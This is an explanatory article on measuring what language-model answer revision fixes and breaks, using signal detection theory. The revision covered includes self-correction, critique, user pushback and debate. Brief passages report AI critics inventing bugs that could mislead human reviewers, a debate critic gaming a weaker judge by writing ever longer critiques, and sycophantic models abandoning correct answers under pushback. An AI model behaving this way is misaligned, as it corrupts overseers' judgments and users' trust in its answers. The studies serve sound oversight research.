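# Answer revision as a detection problem: measuring the errors fixed and the correct answers broken in self-correction, critique, pushback and debate

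## Why revising an answer can help or harm

Answer revision is the practice of having a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reconsider an answer it has already given. The prompt to reconsider may be an instruction to check the work, a reviewer's comments, a user's doubts, or another model's arguments. The model then keeps or changes its answer. People use revision in the hope of fixing mistakes, but the model may also abandon a correct answer.

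Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A second pass fixes 8 of the 20 errors and breaks 8 of the 80 correct answers. Accuracy stays at 80%, so accuracy alone doesn't show that 16 answers changed. Two rates measure these changes. The fix rate is the share of initially wrong answers that end up correct, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The break rate is the share of initially correct answers that end up wrong, here 8 of 80, or 10%.

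A second pass would also finish at 80% if it fixed all 20 errors and broke 20 correct answers, or if it changed nothing. A pass that fixes every error is worth keeping if someone can make it break fewer correct answers, while a pass that changes nothing only wastes computing time. The net result also depends on the initial accuracy, the share of first answers that are correct, because it determines how many answers a second pass can fix and how many it can break.

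### Four ways to prompt a second look

A revision procedure takes a first answer and returns a final one. The model, instruction, inputs and stopping rule define the procedure, so changing any of them creates a new one with its own fix and break rates. Most procedures researchers have tested fall into four setups, which differ mainly in what information the model has when it reconsiders its answer.

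In self-correction without outside feedback, the model receives the original question, its own first answer and an instruction to check that answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, named this intrinsic self-correction. They ran it in three steps: the model answers, then reviews its answer and writes feedback, then answers the question again with the feedback in view. Some methods skip the written feedback and go straight to a new answer, as Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, point out in a survey of the field. Either way, the model gets no new facts, and any improvement has to come from its own further reasoning. (Kamoi and colleagues use "self-correction" more broadly, so that it also covers a model that runs its code or searches the web before revising.)

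In critique, a reviewer, usually another model, reads the question and the answer and writes comments on what is wrong. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained such a reviewer, CriticGPT, which attaches each comment to a quoted passage of the answer. The answer changes only if the first model or a person acts on the critique. If it is the first model, it sees the question, its own answer and the critique together. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT kept some of its comments and deleted others. A flag is an explicit verdict that an answer is wrong, and uptake is the share of flags after which the answer changes.

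Pushback is a user message that doubts or contradicts the answer, with or without a reason. The model sees this message after the conversation so far. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) sent "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after both right and wrong answers, so the challenge carried no information about which answers needed changing.

The term "debate" covers two arrangements. In debate among models, several models, or several copies of one, answer the same question, read one another's answers and then answer again for a fixed number of rounds. In debate before a judge, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them, so the answer being revised is the judge's. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured this revision directly by having each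 judge choose between two statements, read a debate with three turns from each side, and choose again. In many debate experiments, the judge answers only once, at the end, so the results cannot show which judges the debate corrected and which it misled.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, deals with yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with a walker on a foggy night who hears something like footsteps and has to decide whether anyone is there. Airport screeners looking for weapons in suitcases and radiologists reading mammograms face the same kind of decision. The thing to detect is called the signal. Saying yes is a hit if the signal is present and a false alarm if it is absent. Saying no is a miss if the signal is present and a correct rejection if it is absent.

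For answer revision, the signal is "the first answer is wrong", and changing the answer amounts to saying yes. It may seem odd to give the name "signal" to a mistake, but the radiologist's signal is bad news too. The constructed case then fills the four cells like this:

| First answer | Final answer | Outcome | Answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Hit (a fixed error) | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Miss | 12 |
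| Correct | Wrong | False alarm (a broken answer) | 8 |
| Correct | Correct | Correct rejection | 72 |

Revising an answer is not exactly like detection, because a radiologist only has to say that something is there, whereas a model that revises also has to find the right replacement. It may replace one wrong answer with another, which is a miscorrection. The table counts a miscorrection as a miss because the final answer is still wrong, even though the model changed an answer that needed changing. The detection rate includes miscorrections, since it is the share of initially wrong answers that a procedure changes, whatever it changes them to.

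A model may recognize that an answer is wrong without being able to correct it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) includes a test of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on 3,500 trivia questions. When the model checked its own answers, it judged 49.6% of the wrong ones to be wrong. Of the wrong answers it then changed, only 27.4% became correct. The paper treats a correct answer, rather than an error, as the signal, so a "correct rejection" there is a wrong answer that the model rightly judged to be wrong.

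### What a single count hides

A model that never changes its answer has no false alarms, so it gets a perfect score on a test that counts only abandoned correct answers, even though it fixes none of its wrong ones. Lee found that OLMo-2 7B, another small open model, kept every answer, right or wrong, when it had to give its final letter immediately after the challenge, with no room to reason. When allowed a full reply, the same model abandoned 19.7% of its correct answers and fixed 33.7% of its wrong ones.

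At the other extreme, a model that always changes its answer never keeps a wrong one. On true-or-false questions, it would fix all 20 errors in the constructed case but break all 80 correct answers, finishing with 20% accuracy. With four options, if it chose at random among the other three, it would fix only about 7 errors and still break all 80 correct answers.

Real procedures fall between these extremes, where a one-sided count can mislead without looking absurd. Lee challenged Qwen3-4B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, once with replies of at most 96 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and once with up to 1,024. The break rate was 8.4% with short replies and 13.6% with long ones, while the fix rate rose from 12.3% to 43.2%. Pushback lowered the model's accuracy by 1.3 points with short replies, a loss within the range of chance, and raised it by 5.7 points with long ones. Most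 research on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with the user at the expense of the truth, counts only abandoned correct answers, and by that count the longer replies made the model worse. Lee tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters with a single bare challenge, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models, but the problem with counting only abandoned correct answers does.

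Research on self-correction has overlooked the opposite effect, where revision breaks a correct answer. Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Revision stopped once an answer was correct, so it could never break a correct answer. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the answer key, two rounds of self-correction lowered it to 74.7%.

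The same concern arises when people do the checking. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) discusses how to design tests in which candidates check AI-written text. It treats corrected errors as hits and altered true statements as false alarms. It warns that "a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion", and recommends placing true but surprising statements among the errors.

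Counting both broken answers and missed errors still leaves the question of how to weigh them, because the two mistakes are seldom equally harmful. In Landy's example of an airport screener, a false alarm delays a passenger, while a miss may let a bomb onto a plane. Accuracy gives a broken answer and a missed error equal weight, which may suit a quiz but not a hospital. We also need the rates of both fixed errors and broken answers to tell whether a procedure is good at recognising wrong answers or merely quick to change any answer. Signal detection theory describes this difference with two quantities, d′ and criterion.

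### The precedent of exam answers

Long before language models existed, the old advice to stick with your first answer on a multiple-choice exam led education researchers to count both directions of change. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, asked why most people believe the advice when most changes go from wrong to right. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues later described the midterm exams of 1,561 psychology students at the University of Illinois. Of 3,291 changed answers, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 23% from wrong to wrong. A meta-analysis of 75 studies, cited by Procop, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) in *Pathology program directors beliefs on changing answers and literature review*, put the first two figures at 57% and 21%. Ouyang, Harik and colleagues (2019), in *Investigation of answer changes on the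 USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination*, found a narrower margin among 27,830 candidates for a US medical licence. In a one-hour block of 40 to 45 questions, the average candidate changed 0.59 answers from wrong to right and 0.40 from right to wrong. Wirtz and colleagues trace the bad advice to regret. Students remember changing a correct answer better than they remember keeping a wrong one, so they overcount the false alarms. These exam figures don't give a fix rate or a break rate, because they don't include how many answers were wrong or right to begin with. The students also chose which answers to change, and they changed very few.

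Models may not share the students' advantage. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave paid non-expert annotators and five models from 2024 and early 2025 the same task and instructions. Each saw a question with an earlier answer and could keep or revise that answer. On a four-choice test of mathematical reasoning, the annotators' average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while the models' changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of half a point. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that asking for agreement or disagreement with the earlier answer may have encouraged changes.

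### Revision as a check on AI systems

The balance of fixes and breaks matters beyond test scores because some of these setups are also proposed as ways to supervise AI. Developers train models partly on human judgments of their output, and McAleese and colleagues expect that even experts will soon be unable to judge that output reliably. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways models can help people judge it, such as by writing critiques. CriticGPT caught more of the bugs that contractors had planted in code than human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues warn that these invented bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Longer critiques tended to contain more real problems and more imaginary ones.

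Debate before a judge, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, aims at the same problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used it to train a model on maths problems. The model wrote a solution, a second copy of it argued that the solution was wrong, and a weaker model judged who was right. The judge's votes were the training reward. To monitor the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, a single number that draws on all four outcomes. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote more and more, and soon won on almost all problems. Hits alone would not have been enough to monitor the judge, because a judge that nearly always sides with the critic rejects nearly all the correct solutions along with the wrong ones.

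Developers mostly worry that models change their answers too easily under pushback, and they train them to resist. After rolling back an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was refining its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), from Anthropic, reports sycophantic replies in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where the user did not. Anthropic then built training scenarios from the ways users push back, and used an automatic grader that checked, among other things, whether Claude maintained its positions when challenged. Personal advice rarely has a known correct answer, so a grader cannot easily identify the conversations where Claude was wrong at first and the user was right to object. Such training may well lower the break rate, but a model that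 had only become less willing to change any answer, right or wrong, would also do better on that part of the grading.

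## Counting the answers fixed and the answers broken

An evaluator can measure both rates with one set of questions. The evaluator marks each first answer correct or wrong, runs the revision procedure, and marks the final answers by the same rule. Each question then falls into one of four groups: fixed, still wrong, broken or still correct. The counts in these groups give the fix rate (F) and the break rate (B).

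Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, sets out what makes such a count valid. The evaluator has to track individual questions, not just the totals. The scoring rule doesn't need an answer key; a program can be scored by whether it passes its unit tests. The scores before and after revision must also measure the same thing. If a reviewer only labels an answer right or wrong, the answer never changes, so comparing the label with the truth measures the accuracy of the reviewer's verdicts and doesn't count fixes or breaks.

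The two rates have many names. Reitich calls them correction and corruption, while *S²R* (2025) uses "incorrect to correct rate" and "correct to incorrect rate". Some papers report the share of correct answers that stay correct, which is 1 − B.

Even a single scoring rule can mislead if a program has to extract the answer from free text. A model may run out of space before stating a correct answer, and the program then marks it wrong. If the model states that answer on the second pass, it appears to have fixed an error. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these cases from changes where the program could read both answers. They tested 29 combinations of model and task, using open models of up to 12 billion parameters. In the 12 with a substantial share of unreadable answers, changes in readability moved accuracy more than changes in the answers themselves did. Revision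 seemed to do harm when prompts tended to cut replies short, but it seemed to help on the same models and tasks once the prompts were repaired. An evaluator should therefore count unreadable answers separately before interpreting F or B.

### The accuracy identity and the break-even rule

Let p be the initial accuracy. A share 1 − p of the questions start out wrong, and the procedure fixes a fraction F of them, which adds (1 − p)F to accuracy. A share p start out correct, and the procedure breaks a fraction B of them, which subtracts pB. So:

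change in accuracy = (1 − p)F − pB

This is bookkeeping, and it holds exactly for the questions counted. Accuracy rises when the first term is larger than the second, that is, when

F > B · p/(1 − p)

The multiplier p/(1 − p) is the number of correct first answers for each wrong one. It climbs steeply as models improve:

| Initial accuracy | Multiplier | Fix rate needed if B = 2% | Break rate above which a loss is certain |
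|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2% | none |
| 75% | 3 | 6% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 18% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 19 | 38% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | impossible | 1.0% |

The last column follows because F cannot exceed 100%. At 95% accuracy, a procedure that breaks 6% of correct answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error.

Solving the break-even condition for p gives the break-even accuracy, F/(F + B). Revision raises accuracy if the model starts below this value and lowers it if the model starts above. In the constructed case from the previous section, F was 40% and B was 10%, so the break-even accuracy is 80%. The model started at exactly that accuracy, so the second pass produced no net change. With the same rates, revision would add 10 points for a model that starts at 60% and subtract 7.5 points for one that starts at 95%. Two studies can therefore measure the same rates and still report opposite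 effects of revision.

### Two models exchange solutions

Reitich gave 500 generated arithmetic problems to two open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Each model first solved the problems alone, then solved them again with the other model's worked solution in the prompt but no instruction to check it.

| | Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solution | Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 32 | 263 |
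| Still wrong | 49 | 64 |
| Broken | 114 | 10 |
| Still correct | 305 | 163 |
| Accuracy before and after | 83.8% → 67.4% | 34.6% → 85.2% |
| Fix rate | 39.5% | 80.4% |
| Break rate | 27.2% | 5.8% |
| Break-even accuracy | 59.2% | 93.3% |

Llama 3.2 had only 81 errors to fix and broke 114 correct answers, so fixing every error would still have left it 33 answers worse off. Under the break-even rule, it would have needed a fix rate of 27.2% × 419/81, or 141%. It could have avoided the loss only by breaking fewer answers. Since it fixed 32 errors, it would have broken even with 32 breaks, a break rate of 7.6%.

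Mistral gained more than 50 points after revision but finished only seven answers ahead of Llama 3.2 working alone. Anyone with access to both models could have got nearly the same result by asking only Llama 3.2.

Reversing the roles changed F and B as well as the initial accuracy. These rates therefore describe a particular procedure on a particular set of questions and aren't fixed traits of a model.

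### Using the rates on new questions

The identity always holds for the questions already counted, but forecasting is harder because the rates also have to hold for unscored questions. Reitich tested this with three samples of generated arithmetic problems, each divided equally among five depths of nesting. He estimated F and B at each depth from two samples, then combined them with the third sample's initial accuracy to predict its final accuracy. When Llama 3.2 worked from another Llama 3.2 solution, the average prediction error was 0.9 to 1.5 points, depending on the sample. When the two models worked from each other's solutions, it was 2.7 to 5.1 points, and the worst prediction for a single depth was off by 14.4 points.

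A single pair of rates, pooled over all depths, predicted overall accuracy just as well when the mix of problems stayed the same. For Mistral shown Llama 3.2's solutions, both methods were off by about 0.8 points. Reitich then reweighted the test sample so that all the problems came from one depth. The pooled rates were now off by 7.1 points on average, compared with 3.8 for the rates estimated by depth. The pooled rates had done well earlier partly because their errors at different depths cancelled out.

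Ordinary benchmarks don't label questions by depth. Reitich had a third open model, Qwen 2.5, choose between two answers from Llama 3.2 on 1,319 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. This raised accuracy from 71.8% to 74.0%. Question length hardly helped predict where choosing would improve accuracy. The number of sentences was a better predictor, and on questions with six or more, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 51.5%. That is a difference of three answers out of 134, and he picked sentence count after trying six features, so the result is at most worth following up.

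The rates also depend on how the procedure presents its inputs. In another test, Qwen 2.5 chose among four Llama 3.2 answers to each of 200 GSM8K questions. It kept the original answer 79% of the time when that answer was listed first, but only 28% of the time when Reitich shuffled the four. Even then, it chose whichever answer came first 67.5% of the time. Shuffling raised the estimated fix rate from 25.5% to 34.9% and the break rate from 1.7% to 8.4%. Overall accuracy fell from 79.5% to 77.0%, a difference of five answers that could easily be due to chance. But on the 28 questions where the original was wrong and another answer was right, shuffling raised accuracy from 46.4% to 64.3%. On 81 questions where the answers differed but none improved on the original, it lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 59.3%, so Qwen 2.5 had been keeping correct originals partly because they came first.

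Adding another model's material to a revision prompt can also increase the number of correct answers broken. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own short Python programs, all of which already passed their unit tests. It broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material that Mistral had written for the task, it broke 100. The instruction, programs and tests were the same both times. Because every program already worked, the experiment cannot show whether Mistral's material would have helped repair broken ones.

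### Repeated rounds

Many systems revise an answer several times. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, treat this as a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. An answer is either correct or wrong. In each round, a wrong answer becomes correct with probability F, and a correct answer becomes wrong with probability B. If pₜ is the accuracy after t rounds, then

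pₜ₊₁ = (1 − B)pₜ + F(1 − pₜ) = F + (1 − F − B)pₜ

Accuracy stops moving when pₜ₊₁ equals pₜ, which happens at

p\* = F/(F + B)

This resting accuracy is the same number as the break-even accuracy, as it should be, since a round that neither helps nor hurts leaves accuracy where it is. Subtracting p\* from both sides of the recurrence gives

pₜ₊₁ − p\* = (1 − F − B)(pₜ − p\*)

so each round multiplies the distance to the resting accuracy by 1 − F − B. With F at 40% and B at 10%, the resting accuracy is 80% and the distance halves every round. A model that starts at 40% goes to 60%, 70% and 75%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 85% and then 82.5%. The starting point affects how long the approach takes but not where it ends. Individual answers don't settle down either. At 80%, each further round still fixes 8 answers in every 100 and breaks 8 others.

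Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, had already derived the same curve and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They measured the two rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely followed the measured curves. They also artificially set Llama 3 8B's initial accuracy at six levels from 0% to 100%, and the model ended at about the same accuracy each time.

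All of this assumes that F and B stay constant from round to round. There is good reason to doubt that, because the first round fixes mostly easy errors and leaves the harder ones. Suppose that 10 of 20 errors are easy, with a 70% chance of repair, and 10 are hard, with a 10% chance. The first round fixes 8 of the 20, so F is 40%. About 3 easy errors and 9 hard ones remain, so F falls to 25% in the next round. The break rate can fall for a similar reason, since the shakiest correct answers break first. Yang and colleagues allow for different rates on different questions but assume that the averages over a whole dataset stay fixed. In their supporting measurements on Llama 3 8B, both averages barely moved. *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, an earlier version of Liu and Meng's paper, defines both rates separately for each round, which makes any such drift visible.

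Gains that shrink from round to round don't show that the rates of fixing and breaking answers have changed, because constant rates would also produce them. *KOR-Bench* (2024), a test of reasoning from unfamiliar rules, found this pattern, with most of the improvement in the first two of five rounds. A rise followed by a fall is stronger evidence that the rates changed, because with constant rates and F + B below 100%, accuracy can only approach its resting value from one side. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B peaked after two rounds of correction and slipped in the third, but the drop was slight and may be noise. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) gave coding agents feedback between attempts and tested whether features that already worked still did. From the second attempt to the third, the pass rate on these tests rose from 95% to 100% for GPT-5.3-Codex but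 fell from 95% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The chain is safer to apply to one problem at a time. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies it this way to nine competition maths problems that an 8-billion-parameter model couldn't solve even by majority vote over 128 attempts. If F is larger than B on a given problem, after enough rounds most parallel runs will have the correct answer, and a vote among them will select it. The vote can succeed even when F is somewhat smaller than B, because the wrong runs disagree with one another. The method solved five of the nine problems, but one took 80 rounds and about 10 million tokens.

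Liu and Meng use the break-even condition as a stopping rule, under which revision continues only while F/B is greater than p/(1 − p). In experiments with seven models on two maths sets and one set of yes-or-no questions, o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. A break rate of about 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that did not. That boundary makes sense for accurate models, since at 95% accuracy a procedure that fixes one error in ten breaks even at B = 0.53%. It is not a general limit, because a less accurate model could have a higher break rate without losing accuracy overall.

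They also changed the prompt so that GPT-4o-mini had to verify its answer before revising it. Its break rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% break rate can cause a loss of at most two points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds.

Real systems often chain different steps together, and Reitich tested whether rates measured separately for each step can be combined. Mistral answered a problem, answered again after seeing Llama 3.2's solution, and passed the result to Qwen 2.5 to verify and fix. If the last step depends only on whether the incoming answer is right, multiplying the two steps' transition tables should reproduce the change from the first answer to the last. Within each sample the match was close on average, although one entry was off by 0.13 in one group of problems. Forecasts for a new sample were less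 reliable. Using a single set of rates, they missed the final accuracy by 12.1 points on pairs of linear equations and by 10.7 on the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem cut those errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points. Knowing only whether an answer is right may be enough for a rough forecast, but it is safer to measure the whole chain from end to end.

### Chance and sample size

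Suppose a second pass fixes 10 errors and breaks 6 correct answers. The gain of four could be luck. McNemar's test, the usual check for paired data, ignores every question whose score stayed the same and asks whether the changed ones split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Sixteen tosses give a split of 10 to 6 or worse about 45% of the time, so this result is no evidence of a gain. For larger counts, evaluators often use an approximation. With f fixes and b breaks, they compute

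(|f − b| − 1)²/(f + b)

and treat values above 3.84 as significant at the 5% level. Llama 3.2's 32 fixes and 114 breaks give 44.9. The same arithmetic serves to compare two methods on the same questions. In *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026), a new error-correction method alone solved 74 problems out of 500, and picking the best of 16 attempts alone solved 35 others, which gives 13.25.

The exact coin-toss calculation is better when there are few changes. Five changes that all go the same way give a p-value of 0.0625, and it takes six to get below 0.05. *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025) used the exact version for small groups of questions and accepted a new prompt at 0.0625 or less. Those groups contained only questions that the old prompt had got wrong, so the new prompt had no correct answers to break and the test could not measure B.

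McNemar's test is also limited, because it tests only for a net change. Eight fixes and eight breaks give the same result as no changes at all. An evaluator therefore needs to report F and B too, each with an interval. For Llama 3.2 in the arithmetic test, the 95% Wilson interval is 30% to 50% for F and 23% to 32% for B. F is less certain because it is based on 81 answers, while B is based on 419. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests whether models adopt false answers from a text they are shown, calculates intervals for changes between prompts by resampling the questions 5,000 times. It also names one comparison as its main test and calls the rest exploratory, which is a sensible precaution when a paper runs dozens of tests, because some will look significant by chance.

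Full counts make it easy to see where two procedures differ. *BiVerify* (2026) compares three ways of checking maths solutions on the same 543 correct and 647 wrong first answers. The three methods broke similar numbers of correct answers (20, 23 and 22) but fixed 61, 79 and 261 errors. The new method's advantage is clearly its fix rate. However, the 1,190 answers are not fully independent because they come from several models working on the same problems, so an interval calculated as if they were independent will be too narrow.

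F is hard to estimate for a strong model because it makes few errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its errors on a set of harder GSM8K problems, while the more accurate DeepSeek model fixed only 16.7%. But DeepSeek got 94% of the 500 problems right, so its rate rests on about 5 fixes among 30 errors. The exact 95% interval for DeepSeek's rate runs from 6% to 35% and includes GPT-3.5's rate. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. That is plausible and fits the worry about leftover errors in repeated rounds, but these rates are weak evidence for it.

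Some estimates pull rates from small samples toward 50%. Reitich uses Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a fix and half a non-fix to each group's counts so that a tiny sample doesn't produce a rate of exactly 0% or 100%. In one group, the model had three wrong answers and fixed none, but the smoothed fix rate is 12.5%. Readers need the raw counts to see that the model fixed no answers.

Estimating F to within 10 percentage points can take nearly 100 wrong answers. A model that is 80% accurate makes that many errors in about 500 questions, but one that is 99% accurate needs almost 10,000. Supporting a claim that B is below 0.5% takes about 600 correct answers, even if the model breaks none of them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gets around the shortage of errors by planting them, but a model may find planted mistakes easier or harder to fix than its own.

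## Separating the ability to spot errors from the readiness to change

A revision procedure can lower its break rate by distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones more accurately, or by changing fewer answers of both kinds. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the procedure distinguishes the two kinds. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence of error the procedure requires before it changes an answer.

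In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to use a software tool, and their results show why developers need to measure both how well a model tells cases apart and how readily it acts. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on questions that need the tool and on questions that don't), at 65% and 64%. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most questions, including many where it should not have. The models told the two kinds of question apart about equally well, yet gemma-2-9b needed to use the tool more and Phi-3.5-mini needed to use it less, which developers could not have learned from accuracy alone.

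### Two bell curves and a threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that checking an answer yields a single number, the strength of the evidence that the answer is wrong. Wrong answers tend to give higher numbers than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. In the standard version, each group follows a normal distribution, and both distributions have the same spread. The procedure changes an answer when the evidence passes a threshold. d′ is the distance between the two means, in standard deviations, and c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them.

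Nobody can observe these curves directly, but the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are enough to work out both numbers. The link is a function called z, which turns a share into a position on a bell curve. z(x) is the point that has a share x of the curve to its left, counted in standard deviations from the centre. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. In a spreadsheet, the function is NORM.S.INV. The formulas are:

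d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

If the questions in the constructed case from earlier are true-or-false, the fix rate of 40% and break rate of 10% give a d′ of 1.03 and a c of 0.77, since z(40%) is −0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of zero would mean the model changed wrong and correct answers equally often. A positive c means the threshold lies above the midpoint, so the procedure leaves most answers alone unless the evidence is strong.

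Papers measure and name the criterion differently. Landy measures it from the centre of the no-signal curve, so his value is larger by half of d′. Here, a "strict" criterion requires strong evidence before an answer changes. Papers about reviewers often call the same setting "lenient", because the reviewer lets more answers through.

If d′ stays fixed while the threshold moves, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate rise and fall together. Plotting every such pair, with false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical, gives the trade-off curve, also known as the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). It runs from the bottom left, where no answers change, to the top right, where they all do. A larger d′ bends the curve toward the top left corner. Landy proves that the area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows stronger evidence of error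 than a randomly chosen correct one. Under the standard assumptions, d′ = √2 · z(area), so a d′ of 1.03 corresponds to an area of 77%.

The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Landy prefers to add half an answer to each of the four cells before calculating the rates. This makes z finite, but its value then depends on the sample size. A procedure that breaks none of 60 correct answers gets a corrected false-alarm rate of 0.8%, while one that breaks none of 600 gets 0.08%. If their hit rates are equal, the second procedure's d′ is about 0.75 higher.

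### Two models on yes-or-no questions

BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. With only two possible answers, changing a wrong answer fixes it, so the fix rate equals the detection rate, except when answers are unreadable. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counts the four outcomes for several models on 3,270 of these questions. The values of d′ and c below, and the forecasts based on them, are new calculations from those counts.

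| | Llama-3.1-70B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 122 of 349 | 96 of 463 |
| Broken | 159 of 2,921 | 40 of 2,807 |
| Fix rate | 35.0% | 20.7% |
| Break rate | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| d′ | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| c | 0.99 | 1.50 |
| Change in accuracy | −1.1 points | +1.7 points |

Llama fixed more errors than OLMo but lost accuracy. In the table, the main difference between the two models appears to be their criterion, c. The gap in d′ is 0.16, and its approximate 95% interval, from −0.08 to 0.39, includes zero. The gap in c is 0.51, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.63. The theory predicts that with its own d′ and OLMo's criterion, Llama would have gained about 0.4 points instead of losing 1.1.

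This comparison is limited because each model checked its own answers, so a low d′ may mean that a model is poor at checking or that its mistakes are hard to spot. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* shows how much d′ depends on the mistakes. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had a d′ of 1.67 when it judged its own answers to trivia questions. When the wrong answers came from elsewhere, its d′ was 2.57 if they were plausible and 5.08 if they were unrelated to the question. To compare two procedures as checkers, an evaluator should give them the same first answers.

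### The best threshold

The best threshold depends on the initial accuracy (p), the repair rate (r), and the harm of a broken answer relative to the benefit of a fixed one (λ). The repair rate is the chance that changing a wrong answer makes it correct. If the harm and benefit matter equally, λ is 1.

Suppose a model has some evidence about an answer, and let q be the probability, given that evidence, that the answer is wrong. Changing the answer brings an expected benefit of qr and an expected cost of (1 − q)λ. Changing is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which means when

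q > λ/(λ + r)

On a yes-or-no question with λ = 1, the model should therefore change its answer when that answer is more likely wrong than right. If changing a wrong answer corrects it only a third of the time, the model should change its answer only when q is above 75%.

The same rule can be written in terms of the evidence alone. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the answer were wrong than if it were correct. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the answer is wrong, q/(1 − q), equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds before checking, (1 − p)/p. Substituting this gives

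change the answer when likelihood ratio > λp / ((1 − p)r)

The factor p/(1 − p) is the multiplier from the break-even rule. Because of it, a more accurate model needs a stricter threshold even if its ability to check answers is unchanged. Landy derives the general form of this rule for any set of costs and benefits, and notes that when experimenters make one outcome more common or penalize it more heavily, people move their criterion in the right direction but usually not far enough.

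With equal bell curves, the likelihood ratio at a distance x from the midpoint is e^(d′x). Setting this equal to the threshold gives the best criterion:

c\* = ln[λp / ((1 − p)r)] / d′

For the Llama row, p/(1 − p) is 2,921/349, or 8.4. With λ and r both equal to 1, the best criterion is therefore ln(8.4)/1.22, or about 1.75, well above the actual 0.99. At that criterion, the theory predicts a fix rate of 12.8% and a break rate of 0.9%, or about 45 fixes and 27 breaks, for a gain of about 0.5 points.

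The criterion Llama used corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 3.4, which would be best if breaking a correct answer were only 0.4 times as bad as fixing a wrong one is good. OLMo's criterion was, if anything, slightly too strict. The best value, 1.31, would have added another 0.1 points.

Applying Llama's d′ of 1.22 to other levels of accuracy shows how quickly the possible benefit disappears. These figures are also new calculations, and each assumes that the procedure uses the best criterion:

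| Initial accuracy | Likelihood ratio needed, r = 1 | Best gain, r = 1 | Likelihood ratio needed, r = 1/3 | Best gain, r = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 22.9 points | 3 | 3.1 points |
| 75% | 3 | 4.7 points | 9 | 0.4 points |
| 90% | 9 | 0.4 points | 27 | 0.02 points |
| 95% | 19 | 0.06 points | 57 | under 0.01 points |

Adjusting the criterion can prevent revision from doing harm, but it can't produce a large gain for an accurate model. A large gain requires better discrimination or a higher repair rate.

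### Detecting an error without repairing it

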